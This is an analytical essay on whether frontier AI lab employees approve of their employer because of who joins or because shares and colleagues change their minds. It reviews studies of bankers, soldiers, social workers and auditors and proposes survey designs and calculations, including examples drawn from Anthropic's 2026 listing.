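Suppose 1,000 employees sincerely say their shares haven't affected their opinion, and 600 of them are right. A listener who knows nothing else should think it 60 per cent likely that any one of them is right. An employee can't improve on that estimate through introspection, because the 400 who are wrong feel the same way. But suppose 300 of the 600 have repeatedly argued for costly precautions, and only 40 of the 400 have. An employee who remembers doing so can raise the estimate to 300 out of 340, or 88 per cent, and so can a listener who confirms it with colleagues. A listener who has only the employee's word should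 raise it less, since some of the others may exaggerate their record.

The participants also discussed whether owning shares could make an employee more believable. An employee who warns that AI is dangerous, and would lose money if people acted on the warning, can't easily be accused of saying it for the money. One participant thought this argument would work inside the company, where the speaker could tell colleagues that they would all lose money together. It would work less well in public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already assume that companies talk about human extinction because it is good for business.

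### Questions to ask about one witness

Someone deciding how far to trust an employee's opinion of a lab can ask the following questions in order, since an early answer can make some later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly does the employee believe? Someone who thinks only that their own job does good has said nothing about whether the company is net positive.
2. What are the employee's reasons, and can I check them myself? A sound argument is no worse for coming from a shareholder. The history of the belief matters only for whatever I have to take on trust.
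3. When did the employee first believe this, and were they already hoping for a job at a lab? If the belief is older than the hope, pay did not create it. I should then look for equally able people who reached the opposite conclusion and went elsewhere, and skip the next question.
4. If the belief came later, what changed the employee's mind, and would the same thing have happened at a harmful company? A grant of shares or a friendly team would have been just as likely there. A costly decision to postpone a release would not.
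5. What has the company done that should have lowered the employee's opinion, and did it? This applies to lifelong believers and converts alike, since pay can preserve either kind of belief.
6. Who else can confirm the answers? A dated blog post, or a colleague who heard the employee argue for an expensive precaution, is worth more than the employee's own memory of having been impartial.

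## Learning from studies that followed people into other jobs

Daniel's blog post shows what he believed three years before he applied, but few employees leave such a record. Researchers can create one with a panel study, in which they ask the same people the same questions several times. If they first ask before people start a job, the answers show how far those people already differed from people who went elsewhere. Later answers show whether they changed.

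A change after joining may have nothing to do with the job, because people who never joined may have changed too. Drift is the change in opinion over the same period among comparable people who did not join. Suppose that approval of a company rises from 70 to 80 per cent among people who join it, and from 50 to 56 per cent among similar people who don't. The estimated effect of the job is

(80 − 70) − (56 − 50) = 4 percentage points.

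A survey at the end would show a gap of 24 points, but 20 of those points existed before anyone started work. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one, a method economists call difference-in-differences, leaves 4 points as the estimated effect of joining. That estimate is right only if the joiners' views would have changed as much as everyone else's had they not joined.

Many psychologists would expect most of the gap to exist at the start. In 1987 Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become uniform through attraction, selection and attrition, none of which requires anyone to change. As the textbook chapter *Social Dynamics of Organizations* explains, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, and organisations try to recruit people who resemble their founders or senior leaders. Attraction and selection together make up entry selection, and attrition is selective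 leaving.

Schneider's account does not rule out change, though. According to *Public Service Motivation and Reality Shock*, some studies of public servants found that their wish to serve the public rises over time, others that it stays level, and others that it falls. Researchers attribute the rises to Schneider's process and the influence of the workplace, the level results to a stable disposition, and the falls to disappointment with the job. Because the theories can explain every result, they are little help in predicting what will happen at a particular employer.

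### Differences that existed before the job

The clearest evidence of entry selection comes from finance. *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2013. The students played a game in which one player receives €8 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The second player gains no money by returning any, so the researchers used the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

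More than six years later, they traced most of the students and found 221 who had started a permanent job. As students, the 75 who went into finance had returned 14.8 per cent of the money on average, while the 146 who went elsewhere had returned 22.7 per cent, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The threshold model with other attractions included would produce a gap of this size if trustworthiness accounted for slightly less than a tenth of the variation in students' inclination to go into finance. The earlier example assumed that belief accounted for half of the variation in inclination to join.

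Some students had done finance internships by 2013, so the industry might have changed them before the game. But when Gill and colleagues left these students out, the gap grew from 8 to 12 percentage points. Among students in their first three semesters, who had not yet taken any specialised finance courses, the gap was 7 points. These checks don't rule out that students who hoped to become bankers had already begun to think like them.

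Recruitment did not reduce the difference. Of the 83 students who had given finance the highest possible rating as a future career and later found a permanent job, the 46 who got jobs in finance had returned 11.7 per cent and the other 37 had returned 20.8 per cent. Employers may have preferred the less trustworthy candidates, or the more trustworthy ones may have lost interest. The opposite happened in the Zambian health service, where choosing the most talented applicants removed the less prosocial ones.

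The study's main weakness is that the students played the game only once, so it can't show whether working in finance changed them later. Gill and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Alain Cohn and others in which experienced bankers cheated more when reminded of their work than when reminded of their private lives. Later experiments had mixed results. If the effect is real, thinking about their job can change how people behave even if their character stays the same.

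People also suspect economics students of being selfish. The psychologist Adam Grant describes a study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, who could give money to help students in need. Before their first lecture, 71 per cent of those who had chosen economics gave, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Over the whole study, the figures were 62 and 69 per cent. So four points of the seven-point gap were there from the start. The other three could come from studying economics, or from generous students being more likely to drop the subject.

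Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, used difference-in-differences to look for change directly. They followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through four semester-long intermediate microeconomics courses. They measured the students' self-interest with experimental games and asked about their expectations of other people and their views on public policy. The courses had no discernible effect on the students' self-interest or on how selfish they thought others were, regardless of course content.

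In slides presenting an earlier version of the study, Girardi and colleagues suggested two good reasons to expect an effect: students might copy the self-interested people in economic models, or adopt a selfish view of the world to reduce cognitive dissonance. The result counts against an influence that many people took for granted. But one semester is short, and students in an intermediate course have usually studied some economics already, so an introductory course could have changed them before the study began.

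Researchers can also miss entry selection if they look for it too late. In *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013) surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. The survey measured public service motivation, the wish to help other people and society through one's work. Students with more of this motivation were no more likely to prefer the public sector or to end up working there.

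Public service does attract people who want to help. Kjeldsen (2012), in *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation*, compared first-year and final-year students on many Danish courses. Future nurses, teachers, social workers and physiotherapists had high motivation in every year, including the first. They had already sorted themselves by choosing a profession, so the choice between a public and a private clinic sorted them little further. Sorting can also happen later. Kjeldsen cites a study of American lawyers in which public service motivation did not predict their first job but did make later jobs in the public sector more likely.

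Even the direction of selection varies by country. Gill and colleagues cite one study in which Indian students who cheated in a laboratory task were keener than others to work for the government, and another in which Danish students who cheated were less keen. Applicants' honesty apparently matters less than what people in their country expect a government job to offer.

### Changes after people joined

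Military training is a good test of whether immersion changes people, since recruits live with their colleagues and have little control over their day. In *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn followed 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians for 54 weeks. They measured personality traits and self-esteem four times, first at the start of an 18-week basic training, and weighted the civilians to make the two groups more comparable.

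At the start, the soldiers were more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians. During training, their conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem rose more than the civilians' did. Which process mattered more for these soldiers therefore depends on the trait. Selection and training both contributed to their conscientiousness, while only selection contributed to their lower open-mindedness.

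Heitz and colleagues found no further difference in how the two groups changed after the training ended. If they had first surveyed people in week 19, they would have found no sign that the army had changed anyone, and might have attributed all of the soldiers' distinctive traits to selection. The study's main weakness is that the number of respondents fell from 1,632 to as few as 288. If the soldiers who changed most were the most willing to keep answering, the later results could be misleading.

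An older German study had a different result. In *Military training and personality trait development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) asked whether military service changes men's personalities or attracts men with certain personalities. According to Truthout's *how the military can change personalities slightly*, the researchers measured the personalities of about 1,300 young men four times over six years, and about 250 of the men served in the military. Those who at school had been less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience were more likely to enlist. After training, the recruits were less agreeable than the comparison group, and the difference was still there five years later.

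The change was small. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports effects of 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations. On other traits, the recruits and the comparison group matured in much the same way. Without the comparison group, changes that come with being a young adult would have looked like effects of the army.

The comparison group also limits what the German study can show. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man* explains that the other men had chosen civilian service. In Germany this often meant looking after sick or elderly people, which might make a person more agreeable, so part of the difference in agreeableness could come from civilian service. That service might also have made the men more conscientious, which would help explain why the German recruits did not pull ahead on that trait as the Swiss soldiers did.

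We can't learn much about ordinary office work from either study. The classic source on that is Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), which tracked 171 newly hired auditors in eight of the largest American accounting firms. Chatman assessed how closely each recruit's values matched the firm's. Recruits who matched well on arrival adjusted faster. Those who had the most vigorous socialisation, meaning the firm's efforts to pass on its ways, fitted its values better than those who had less.

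This suggests that firms can change recruits' values, but everyone in the study had joined one of the firms, so their changes can't be compared with those of outsiders. Recruits who were growing to like a firm might also have sought out more contact with colleagues, in which case the improving fit caused some of the socialisation. Chatman says the results give "some support" to the hypotheses. *Selection-socialization control in auditing firms*, a University of Arizona dissertation, found no evidence that people who had spent longer in a firm perceived its values more similarly.

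Chatman's study is also unusual in measuring who left. Recruits whose values were closest to the firm's were more satisfied, more often intended to stay, and did stay longer. This is an example of Schneider's third process, and it means that a survey of only the auditors who remained would probably overstate the effect of the firm's training on their values.

### Changes that ran against the ideal

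The Danish physiotherapists are the best example of a job making people less committed to what it stands for. Their public service motivation had not influenced where they went to work, and it fell sharply once they started. Kjeldsen and Jacobsen interpret this drop as the shock of finding out what the job was really like. Motivation fell less in the public sector than in the private.

All of the physiotherapists left university and started work, so we can't compare them with similar people who stayed at university. Some of the fall in their public service motivation could have happened even if they hadn't started work. The difference between the sectors is more informative, because both groups left university for work at about the same time, and public service motivation had not determined which sector they entered. Something about working in a public organisation probably protected that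 motivation, although people in the two sectors may have differed in other ways.

Kjeldsen's dissertation adds a similar panel of Danish social workers, surveyed in 2010 as final-year students and in 2011 as employees. Their compassion fell substantially, their commitment to the public interest hardly changed, and their interest in shaping policy rose. A single motivation score would have combined the fall and the rise. Kjeldsen warns that few of the social workers went into the private sector, so this panel provides less evidence about differences between sectors.

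She also interviewed some of them before and after they started work. One who had said as a student that everybody deserves help complained, after seven months in a local authority, about clients who "just want to get stuff". Others said paperwork and heavy caseloads had led them to replace home visits with phone calls. Some had become more interested in policy because they could now see how to improve the service from within.

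Some of the employers had encouraged the loss of compassion. Seven of the social workers in public jobs said that colleagues and managers had immediately taught them not to use "the pity argument" when making a case for a client. One had at first felt she didn't belong because her manager kept hearing pity in whatever she said. By the time of the interview, she was explaining that a social worker has to describe objectively why a client needs help. She had moved from the ideal that brought her into the profession towards the one her office worked by.

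A private nurse in another of Kjeldsen's studies described influence in the opposite direction. Managers told staff that patients had to be satisfied because "this is our entire means of existence". She added that a nurse would want to satisfy patients anyway. She may be right, but when an employee's ideals and the employer's interests both favor the same behavior, the employee will struggle to tell which is motivating them.

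### What carries over to a belief about an employer

The studies found selection and change in different proportions:

| Study | What it measured | Difference before entry | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | Trustworthiness in a game | About half a standard deviation | Not measured |
| Girardi and colleagues | Self-interest and policy opinions | Removed by the design | None discernible, except perhaps on immigration |
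| Kjeldsen and Jacobsen | Wish to serve the public | None between sectors | Sharp fall, smaller in public jobs |
| Chatman | Match with the firm's values | Better-matched recruits stayed longer | Closer match after more socialisation |
| Jackson and colleagues | Personality | Lower agreeableness, neuroticism and openness | Slightly lower agreeableness |
| Heitz and colleagues | Personality and self-esteem | Higher conscientiousness, lower open-mindedness | Rises during training, then no further difference |

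Selection was strongest where people chose between very different careers, and absent where they chose between two versions of the same one. Change was clearest when people entered a new daily routine, while a university course that took up a few hours a week did little. Averaging these results and applying the answer to frontier labs would be a mistake, because half a standard deviation in a trust game and a small shift in agreeableness measure different things.

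Most of these studies measured traits or values, and opinions of an employer may not follow the same pattern. Personality changes slowly, but an employee can revise an opinion of a company in an afternoon after reading an internal memo, so the military studies may understate how much a job can change opinions. Selection on belief in the company could also be much stronger than any selection Gill and colleagues found, because many applicants to a frontier lab think hard about whether it does good, while few students consider their own trustworthiness before applying to a bank.

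We also learn little about what people think of an employer from their traits. A student who keeps most of the money in a game may believe banks do more harm than good and still want to work in one. Chatman's measure comes somewhat closer to measuring this opinion, since someone who shares a company's values is likely to approve of it. But an auditor can share a firm's commitment to accuracy without believing the world is better off because the firm exists.

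The social workers in the Danish studies lost some of their compassion partly because they met clients and saw what the work was like. Daily work could similarly disappoint people who join a lab to make AI safer, so working there need not make staff think better of the lab. However, a social worker can become less compassionate and still think that the service does good.

Girardi and colleagues came closest to measuring a belief about the world, because they asked students about policy as well as observing their behaviour. They found no change in students' self-interest, but the courses may have made students somewhat less opposed to highly restrictive immigration policies. A single shift among several questions could be chance. If the shift is real, people can change an opinion while their values stay the same, and a study that measured only values would miss the change.

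American research on military attitudes comes closer to the question of what people think of their own institution. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) reviews surveys in which military personnel were more patriotic, nationalist and conservative than the average civilian. Young men entering the military differed only slightly from their peers, while senior officers held markedly more conservative and militant views on many issues. Service might have changed the officers' minds, but officers and enlistees are also different kinds of recruits, and those who disagreed with the institution may have left before they could become senior.

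None of these studies isolates the effect of money. *A bigger paycheck tends to come with personality changes* (Dolan, 2026) reports the nearest evidence, an analysis of 11 long-running studies covering up to 134,515 workers. Pay rises tended to come before small gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability and slight falls in agreeableness and extraversion. This order makes it less likely that the personality changes caused the pay rises, but a promotion usually brings new duties and colleagues as well as money, and any of these could have changed people. A pay rise also gives an employee less reason to think well of the company than a large shareholding would, because the salary is worth the same whatever happens to the share price.

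## Testing the two explanations on AI lab staff

Researchers can't use evidence about bankers, soldiers and social workers to measure how much of the approval at a frontier lab comes from selection. They would have to question lab applicants before any company makes them an offer, and keep questioning them wherever they end up. The Swiss army study used the same basic method. At a lab, the hard part would be getting people to answer honestly and to keep answering after they resign.

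### Questioning applicants before any offer

In an ideal experiment, a lab would hire people at random and pay them random amounts. No company will do that, so the best feasible substitute is a panel study of everyone who applies for a set of jobs over, say, a year. Applicants would answer the first questionnaire when they apply, before the company has assessed them. The researchers would then repeat it every six months for at least two years with all applicants, including those who were rejected, declined an offer, or joined and later left. They would also survey outsiders with similar skills who never applied, on the same schedule. The researchers should fix the survey dates in advance, because contacting people only when they resign or win promotion will catch them in an unusual mood.

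Researchers should ask employees how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the company is net positive. A yes-or-no question would miss the change in an employee who moves from 55 to 90 per cent. Separate questions should cover the job claim and the replacement claim, which people easily confuse with the claim that the company is net positive.

People who decline an offer help show at which stage entry selection happens. Suppose 40 per cent of comparable outsiders think a lab is net positive, as do 55 per cent of its applicants, 62 per cent of the people it offers jobs to and 70 per cent of those who accept. Of the 30-point difference between recruits and outsiders, 15 points come from who applies, 7 from whom the lab chooses and 8 from who accepts. If the lab made 250 offers and 200 people accepted, only 15 of the 50 who declined would think it is net positive.

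Those 50 are also a natural comparison group for measuring drift, since the company judged them good enough for the same jobs. But they were more sceptical to begin with, and many will have joined a rival lab that also gives them shares and enthusiastic colleagues. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer may be a better comparison, because they wanted the job and differ little from those who narrowly got one, though some may think worse of the company out of resentment.

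Applicants who suspect that the company will see their answers have a reason to flatter it. Their exaggeration would make it look as if people join because they already believe in the company. It would also hide later change, since someone who claims to approve at the start won't appear to have changed their mind. A university or survey firm should therefore hold the answers and give the company only totals for large groups. Each person needs a private code so that the researchers can link their answers over time. Even so, an employee on a team of six may worry that a job title and a start date are enough to identify them.

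### Splitting the gap between staff and outsiders

Suppose the lab hires those 200 people, and the researchers question them again two years later. By then 40 have left.

| Group | Approved at application | Approve two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable outsiders | 40% | 44% |
| All 200 hires | 140 (70%) | Unknown |
| The 160 hires who remain | 120 (75%) | 144 (90%) |

The remaining staff are now 46 points more favourable than outsiders. Three subtractions split that gap:

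entry selection = 70 − 40 = 30 points

selective leaving = 75 − 70 = 5 points

change beyond drift = (90 − 75) − (44 − 40) = 11 points

Entry selection accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Approval was 70 per cent among recruits and is 90 per cent among remaining staff, but this 20-point difference overstates the job's effect because it includes 5 points from selective leaving and 4 from drift.

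The number of approvers among the 160 rose by 24, but more than 24 people may have changed their minds. If 6 of the original 120 approvers stopped approving, then 30 of the 40 doubters must have started. The researchers should publish both numbers, because people who change their minds in either direction can be better evidence about a company than people who don't.

A study of this size would leave much uncertainty. If 30 staff came to approve and 6 stopped approving, while among 400 outsiders 40 came to approve and 24 stopped, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 11 points would run from about 3 to 19. Four times as many people in each group would narrow it to about 7 to 15. Few labs hire 800 people for comparable jobs in a year, so researchers may need to combine several labs or several years.

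Dishonest first answers would change all three estimates. If 10 of the 140 recruits who said they approved were pretending, and all 10 stayed and now sincerely approve, then entry selection would account for 25 points, selective leaving for about 4, and changes in views after joining for about 17.

If people warmed to the company while they were thinking of applying, the panel would also count that change as entry selection. Researchers could start earlier, for instance with doctoral students in machine learning, but most would never join the lab, and if 4 per cent did, a study would need 5,000 students to get 200 hires. Asking applicants when they first considered working at a lab is much cheaper, and would at least identify those who had wanted the job for years.

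### Finding the people who left

The 11 points cover only the people who stayed, and some of them may have stayed because their opinion of the company improved. Of the 40 people who left, 20 approved of the company when they applied. We need to know how many of the 40 approve now to judge how opinion changed among everyone who joined.

Even if nobody can find the 40 who left, we can calculate the limits. If none of them approves now, 144 of the original 200 hires do, or 72 per cent. If all of them approve, 184 do, or 92 per cent. Approval in the whole cohort has therefore risen by between 2 and 22 points since application. After subtracting 4 points for drift, the change is between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 18. So although nine in ten of the remaining staff approve, the researchers couldn't rule out that joining the lab had made people slightly less favourable on average.

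The main advantage of these bounds over guessing that the leavers resemble the stayers is that they need no assumption about why people left. A few interviews with leavers can also narrow them considerably. If 30 of the 40 leavers reply and 12 of those approve, approval in the whole cohort must lie between 78 and 83 per cent, a range of 5 points instead of 20, and the change beyond drift must lie between 4 and 9 points. A researcher with a small budget should therefore spend it on finding former employees before surveying more current ones.

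The same arithmetic applies to current staff who don't reply. If 100 of the 160 answer and 90 of them approve, approval among all 160 could be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Doubters may be especially reluctant to answer a survey about their employer, so we can't assume the true figure is near the middle.

### Cheaper tests and their predictions

A panel study takes years, and a lab may refuse to help. Researchers can get partial answers sooner by comparing groups of staff for whom the two explanations predict different results. The table lists belief change driven by pay separately from belief change that comes from learning from evidence, because the two predict different results.

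| Comparison | Selection alone | Pay-driven change | Learning from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short service | Recruits approve on arrival; approval rises only as doubters leave | Approval rises as a person's stake grows | Approval rises or falls after events that staff witness |
| Cohorts hired at different pay | Better-paid recruits approve less on arrival | Better-paid recruits come to approve more | Pay makes no difference among people who see the same events |
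| People who move between labs | Opinions of both labs stay as they were before the move | Opinions follow the person's shares | Opinion of the old lab lasts; opinion of the new one depends on its conduct |
| Before and after a jump in share value | No immediate change | Approval rises, mostly among people with more to gain | No change unless the event reveals something about the company |
| Before and after leaving or selling | Leavers approved less before they left | Approval falls after a sale | Approval lasts until new evidence arrives |
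| Statements from before joining | Already favourable | Turn favourable once the job is in prospect | Turn favourable after events that the person can point to |

Immersion is missing from the table because it can look like either kind of change, depending on whether colleagues pass on sound evidence or their own bias.

### Length of service

The simplest test is to survey everyone at a lab once and compare new recruits with veterans. Suppose that 74 per cent of people in their first three months approve of the company, compared with 92 per cent of people with four years' service. That 18-point gap wouldn't by itself show that working there for four years raises approval.

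But selective leaving could produce much of that. In the earlier example, where doubters resigned more often than approvers, it added 10 points in three years without changing anyone's mind. The veterans may also have been more enthusiastic from the start. People who join a small company with an uncertain future often believe in its purpose, while people who join once it is rich and famous have more reasons to come. Managers may also have screened early recruits more carefully.

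A single survey can't separate the effect of length of service from that of joining year, because everyone with four years' service joined at about the same time. Repeating the survey a year later with the same private codes would help. If people who joined in 2024 become more favourable between the two surveys, their joining year can't explain the change. But if the company does something impressive in between, everyone's opinion may rise, and the rise would be mistaken for an effect of the extra year's service. Comparing staff with outsiders who heard the same news removes part of that problem, but staff may know details that outsiders don't.

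If approval climbs quickly in the first six months and then levels off, colleagues are a more likely cause than shares, which usually accumulate over several years. But a recruit may start thinking about the whole grant when they sign the contract, so an early rise wouldn't rule out pay.

### Cohorts hired at different pay

Comparing cohorts by pay is more useful, because selection and pay-driven change predict opposite results. Under the threshold model, better-paid recruits should approve less on arrival. If pay then changes minds, their approval should rise faster than that of lower-paid recruits. Surveying recruits on their first day and again two years later could reveal both effects, while the later survey alone might show no difference because the two had cancelled out.

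The value of Anthropic employees' holdings varies enormously. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91. At the listing price of $83, an employee could gain about $80 from an option with that exercise price, but almost nothing from one with an exercise price near $83. The research firm Hill.com estimated that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees had passed $100 million.

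These differences mostly follow date of joining and seniority, so simply comparing richer and less rich employees would repeat the problem with length of service. Researchers should look for people who joined at about the same time for similar jobs but received different stakes by chance. For example, a company might promise two engineers $1 million of stock each. One starts when the company values its shares at $10 and receives 100,000 shares. The other starts a month later, after a new valuation of $20, and receives 50,000. At $83 a share, their stakes are worth $8.3 million and $4.15 million. If the engineers didn't choose their start dates with the valuation in mind, a difference in how their opinions change is reasonable evidence about the effect of the extra $4.15 million.

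Researchers could also compare employees under Anthropic's donation scheme. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part, and that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees but only one for each pledged by newer employees. If some people joined just before the cutoff and others just after it, the two groups should be similar apart from how much good a higher share price can do through their donations. Researchers would have to compare everyone eligible in each group, because people who choose to pledge probably differ from those who don't.

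A null result would still be hard to interpret. Hill.com estimates that nearly every Anthropic employee became a millionaire at the listing, so hardly any of its staff lack a large stake. If the first million changes a person's opinion and the next ten million have no further effect, employees with very different holdings will have similar opinions even though pay has influenced all of them.

### People who move between labs

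When an engineer leaves one frontier lab for another, their shares, colleagues and sources of information change, but they bring their earlier beliefs and character with them. Researchers should ask movers about both companies, before and after the move. Suppose that before moving, an engineer gives the old lab a 70 per cent chance of being net positive and the new lab 50 per cent. A year after moving, they give the old lab 55 per cent and the new lab 75.

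That pattern fits pay-driven change, since the engineer now has more to gain from thinking well of the new lab. It fits immersion equally well. It could also be selection, if the engineer's opinions changed first and prompted the move. Surveying the engineer every few months would distinguish selection from the other two, because the opinions would shift while the engineer still worked at the old lab. But that early shift might still be pay-driven if the engineer already expected a job offer.

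An engineer who changes labs will still know what they saw at the old one, so an opinion based on what they learned there should survive the move, whether it was good or bad. If people regularly lose their admiration for a company within months of leaving it, and no new information about it has emerged in that time, something other than evidence was probably sustaining that admiration.

Employees who change companies are a small and unrepresentative group. Many leave because they are unhappy, and those who move for higher pay may care less than their colleagues about whether a lab does good. Some keep shares in their old company, which gives them a stake in both. Takeovers avoid part of this problem because a whole team gets a new employer without having applied to it. Team members can still resign, so researchers must also follow those who refuse to transfer.

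### Jumps in share value

A sudden rise in a company's share price makes employees richer without changing who works there that week. If their approval of the company rises within days, differences in who joins and who leaves can't explain it. Anthropic's stock market listing looks like an ideal opportunity to test this.

The company filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and set the price at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. Trading began the next day. Canelakes reports that the shares opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. Over those three trading days, the value of an employee's 100,000 shares would have fallen from about $11.2 million to $8.8 million.

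But employees had expected most of that money. They had known for weeks that the listing was coming, and investors had valued the company at $350 billion in a staff share sale earlier in the year. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that, before the shares opened, futures trading pointed to a 25 per cent rise. If the prospect of wealth changes beliefs, much of the change had probably happened before November.

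The part that was a surprise may be too small to matter. Suppose each tenfold increase in an employee's wealth doubles the odds they give that the company is net positive, and an employee starts out 80 per cent confident that it is. The shares fell by about 10 per cent between the first day's close and 23 November. If the employee's wealth fell by the same proportion, their confidence would drop to 79.5 per cent, too small a change for a survey to detect. If their wealth had quadrupled over the whole year, their confidence would have risen to 86 per cent. Researchers could detect that, but employees could also learn a great deal about the company in a year.

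Other events around the time of a listing could also affect employees' opinions. Protesters gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange on the first day of trading. The registration statement gave staff new information about how the company is run, which may have led some to revise their opinion. On 23 November, technology shares jumped after Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reinstated its chief executive, but Anthropic's shares fell. To allow for such news, researchers could compare how opinions change among employees who hold many shares and those who hold few. They would need answers from before the registration statement, and a survey started now would be too late to collect them.

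Staff also could not turn most of their new wealth into cash. Dina reports that they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the maximum at 315 million shares for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. More shares are released on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and a larger batch follows after the company publishes its annual results. These later releases include Class N shares, which Anthropic says mainly belong to strategic business partners, so their size is a poor guide to how much staff can sell. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders face restrictions of up to a year.

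Employees who can't sell because of the restrictions still gain or lose with the company, so a survey in December 2026 would cover people whose stake is at its largest. By late 2027, a survey could include many who have sold.

### Leaving and selling

People can leave a company and keep their shares, or sell their shares and stay. Comparing these groups helps to separate the effect of pay from the effect of colleagues. If immersion sustains approval of the company, approval should fade after people leave, whether or not they sell. If the stake sustains it, approval should fade after a sale, even among people who still work with the same colleagues. This second prediction follows from Mayraz's model but not from Dickens's, so pay could still have caused the belief even if opinions don't change after a sale.

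However, employees choose whether to sell, and their choice may reflect what they think of the company. In the sale at a $350 billion valuation, staff sold less than the $6 billion of shares that investors wanted to buy because they were holding on for the listing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Those who sold may have been less confident in the company's future, or may just have wanted money to buy a house. If sellers later approve of the company less than holders do, we can't conclude that selling lowered their approval.

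Release dates offer a way round this if some employees can sell earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Imagine two similar groups of staff, one free to sell in December and the other in February. By the end of January, 40 per cent of the first group have sold some shares and nobody in the second has. If average confidence in the company is 2 points lower in the first group than in the second, and was equal before December, the estimated effect on the people who sold is

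2 / 0.4 = 5 percentage points.

The calculation compares everyone in each group, including the people who kept their shares, so the result isn't biased by the more sceptical employees being keener to sell. It assumes that being free to sell changes employees' opinions only if they sell. An employee who could sell and decides not to might come to believe more firmly in the company to justify the decision, which would make the estimate too low.

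Former employees are also hard to interview. Some will remember that OpenAI once made leavers promise not to criticise it. Others want a reference, have friends at the company, or still own shares. A former employee may also have a new interest, such as a job at a rival or at a group that campaigns against the labs. Researchers should ask leavers what shares they own and where they work now. If a leaver's views changed only after starting a new job, that job may have caused the change.

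### What staff wrote before they joined

Many researchers and engineers blogged or posted about AI companies before they worked for one. Unlike interview answers, these statements don't depend on anyone's memory. Investigators could draw a random sample of staff, search for everything each person published about the company before joining, and have two readers classify each statement as favourable, unfavourable or neither. The readers should not know whether the writer later joined, because a reader who knows could easily see enthusiasm that isn't there.

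The readers will sometimes agree by chance. If each reader randomly labelled 80 per cent of statements favourable and the rest unfavourable, they would still agree 68 per cent of the time. An agreement rate of 70 per cent would therefore be almost no evidence that their labels are reliable.

Missing statements are a bigger problem. Suppose 60 people in a sample of 200 wrote something usable before joining, and 45 of them were favourable. The proportion of the whole sample who approved before joining could be anywhere from 22.5 to 92.5 per cent. People who publish their opinions may hold stronger views than those who don't, and some people delete their criticisms of a company before applying to it. Archived copies of web pages can recover some of those criticisms.

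The date of a statement also matters, as it did for Daniel's blog post. The researchers should give most weight to statements a person made before first showing an interest in working at a lab. There may be hardly any such statements about a young company. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so someone who joined in its first year had little chance to form an opinion of it beforehand.

### Why change does not show that pay caused it

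If the 11 points of change beyond drift in the panel are real, something connected with the job made staff more favourable than they would otherwise have been. It may have been pay, but the same people also got new colleagues and access to inside information, and many of them moved to a new city.

Suppose that, by an accident of valuation dates, half of the 160 remaining hires received twice as many shares as the other half. Approval beyond drift rose by 13 points among those with the larger grants and by 9 points among the rest, so we estimate that doubling the grant adds 4 points. These data alone can't show the total effect of the shares, because that depends on how the effect grows with the size of the grant. If twice as many shares have twice the effect, the smaller grant added 4 points and the larger one 8. Pay then explains 6 points of the average 11-point rise, and everything else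 explains 5. If the first shares matter most, the smaller grant could have added all 9 points and the larger one all 13, and pay would explain the whole rise.

Researchers could also compare remote staff with office staff. Remote staff may own as many shares but spend less time with colleagues. If their opinions change much less, immersion is probably important, although people who choose remote work may differ in other ways. Another test is to ask staff about rival labs. Owning shares in one company gives a person little reason to think better of its competitors, so if staff become equally favourable towards all the labs, the cause is more likely to be something they have learned or absorbed about the industry as a whole.

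Researchers could test whether staff learn from evidence by asking recruits at the start which events would lower their opinion of the company, then checking whether it falls when one of those events happens. Staff who raise their opinion after good news but don't lower it after bad news are not simply following the evidence. The test would not show whether their shares or their colleagues kept them from doing so.

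Comparisons inside one company also miss any effect that pay has on newcomers by shaping their colleagues' opinions, because newcomers with small and large grants hear the same opinions. To detect that effect, researchers would need a comparison group of people who do similar work among colleagues who own no shares, for instance at a government institute that tests AI models. Those people chose a lower-paying employer, so researchers would again need to know what they thought before they joined.

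## Reading the evidence that already exists

Nobody appears to have followed the same frontier lab employees over time, through such a panel study or in any other way. The evidence consists of individuals' statements, insiders' impressions, press reports, and surveys that each person answered once. It isn't enough to calculate how much of the approval at any lab comes from who joins and how much from joining itself, but some of it fits one explanation better than the other.

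### Carlsmith before and after joining

Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and before starting the new job. He wrote that he thought Anthropic was net positive once each possible outcome was weighted by its probability. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and telling the public about it. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race.

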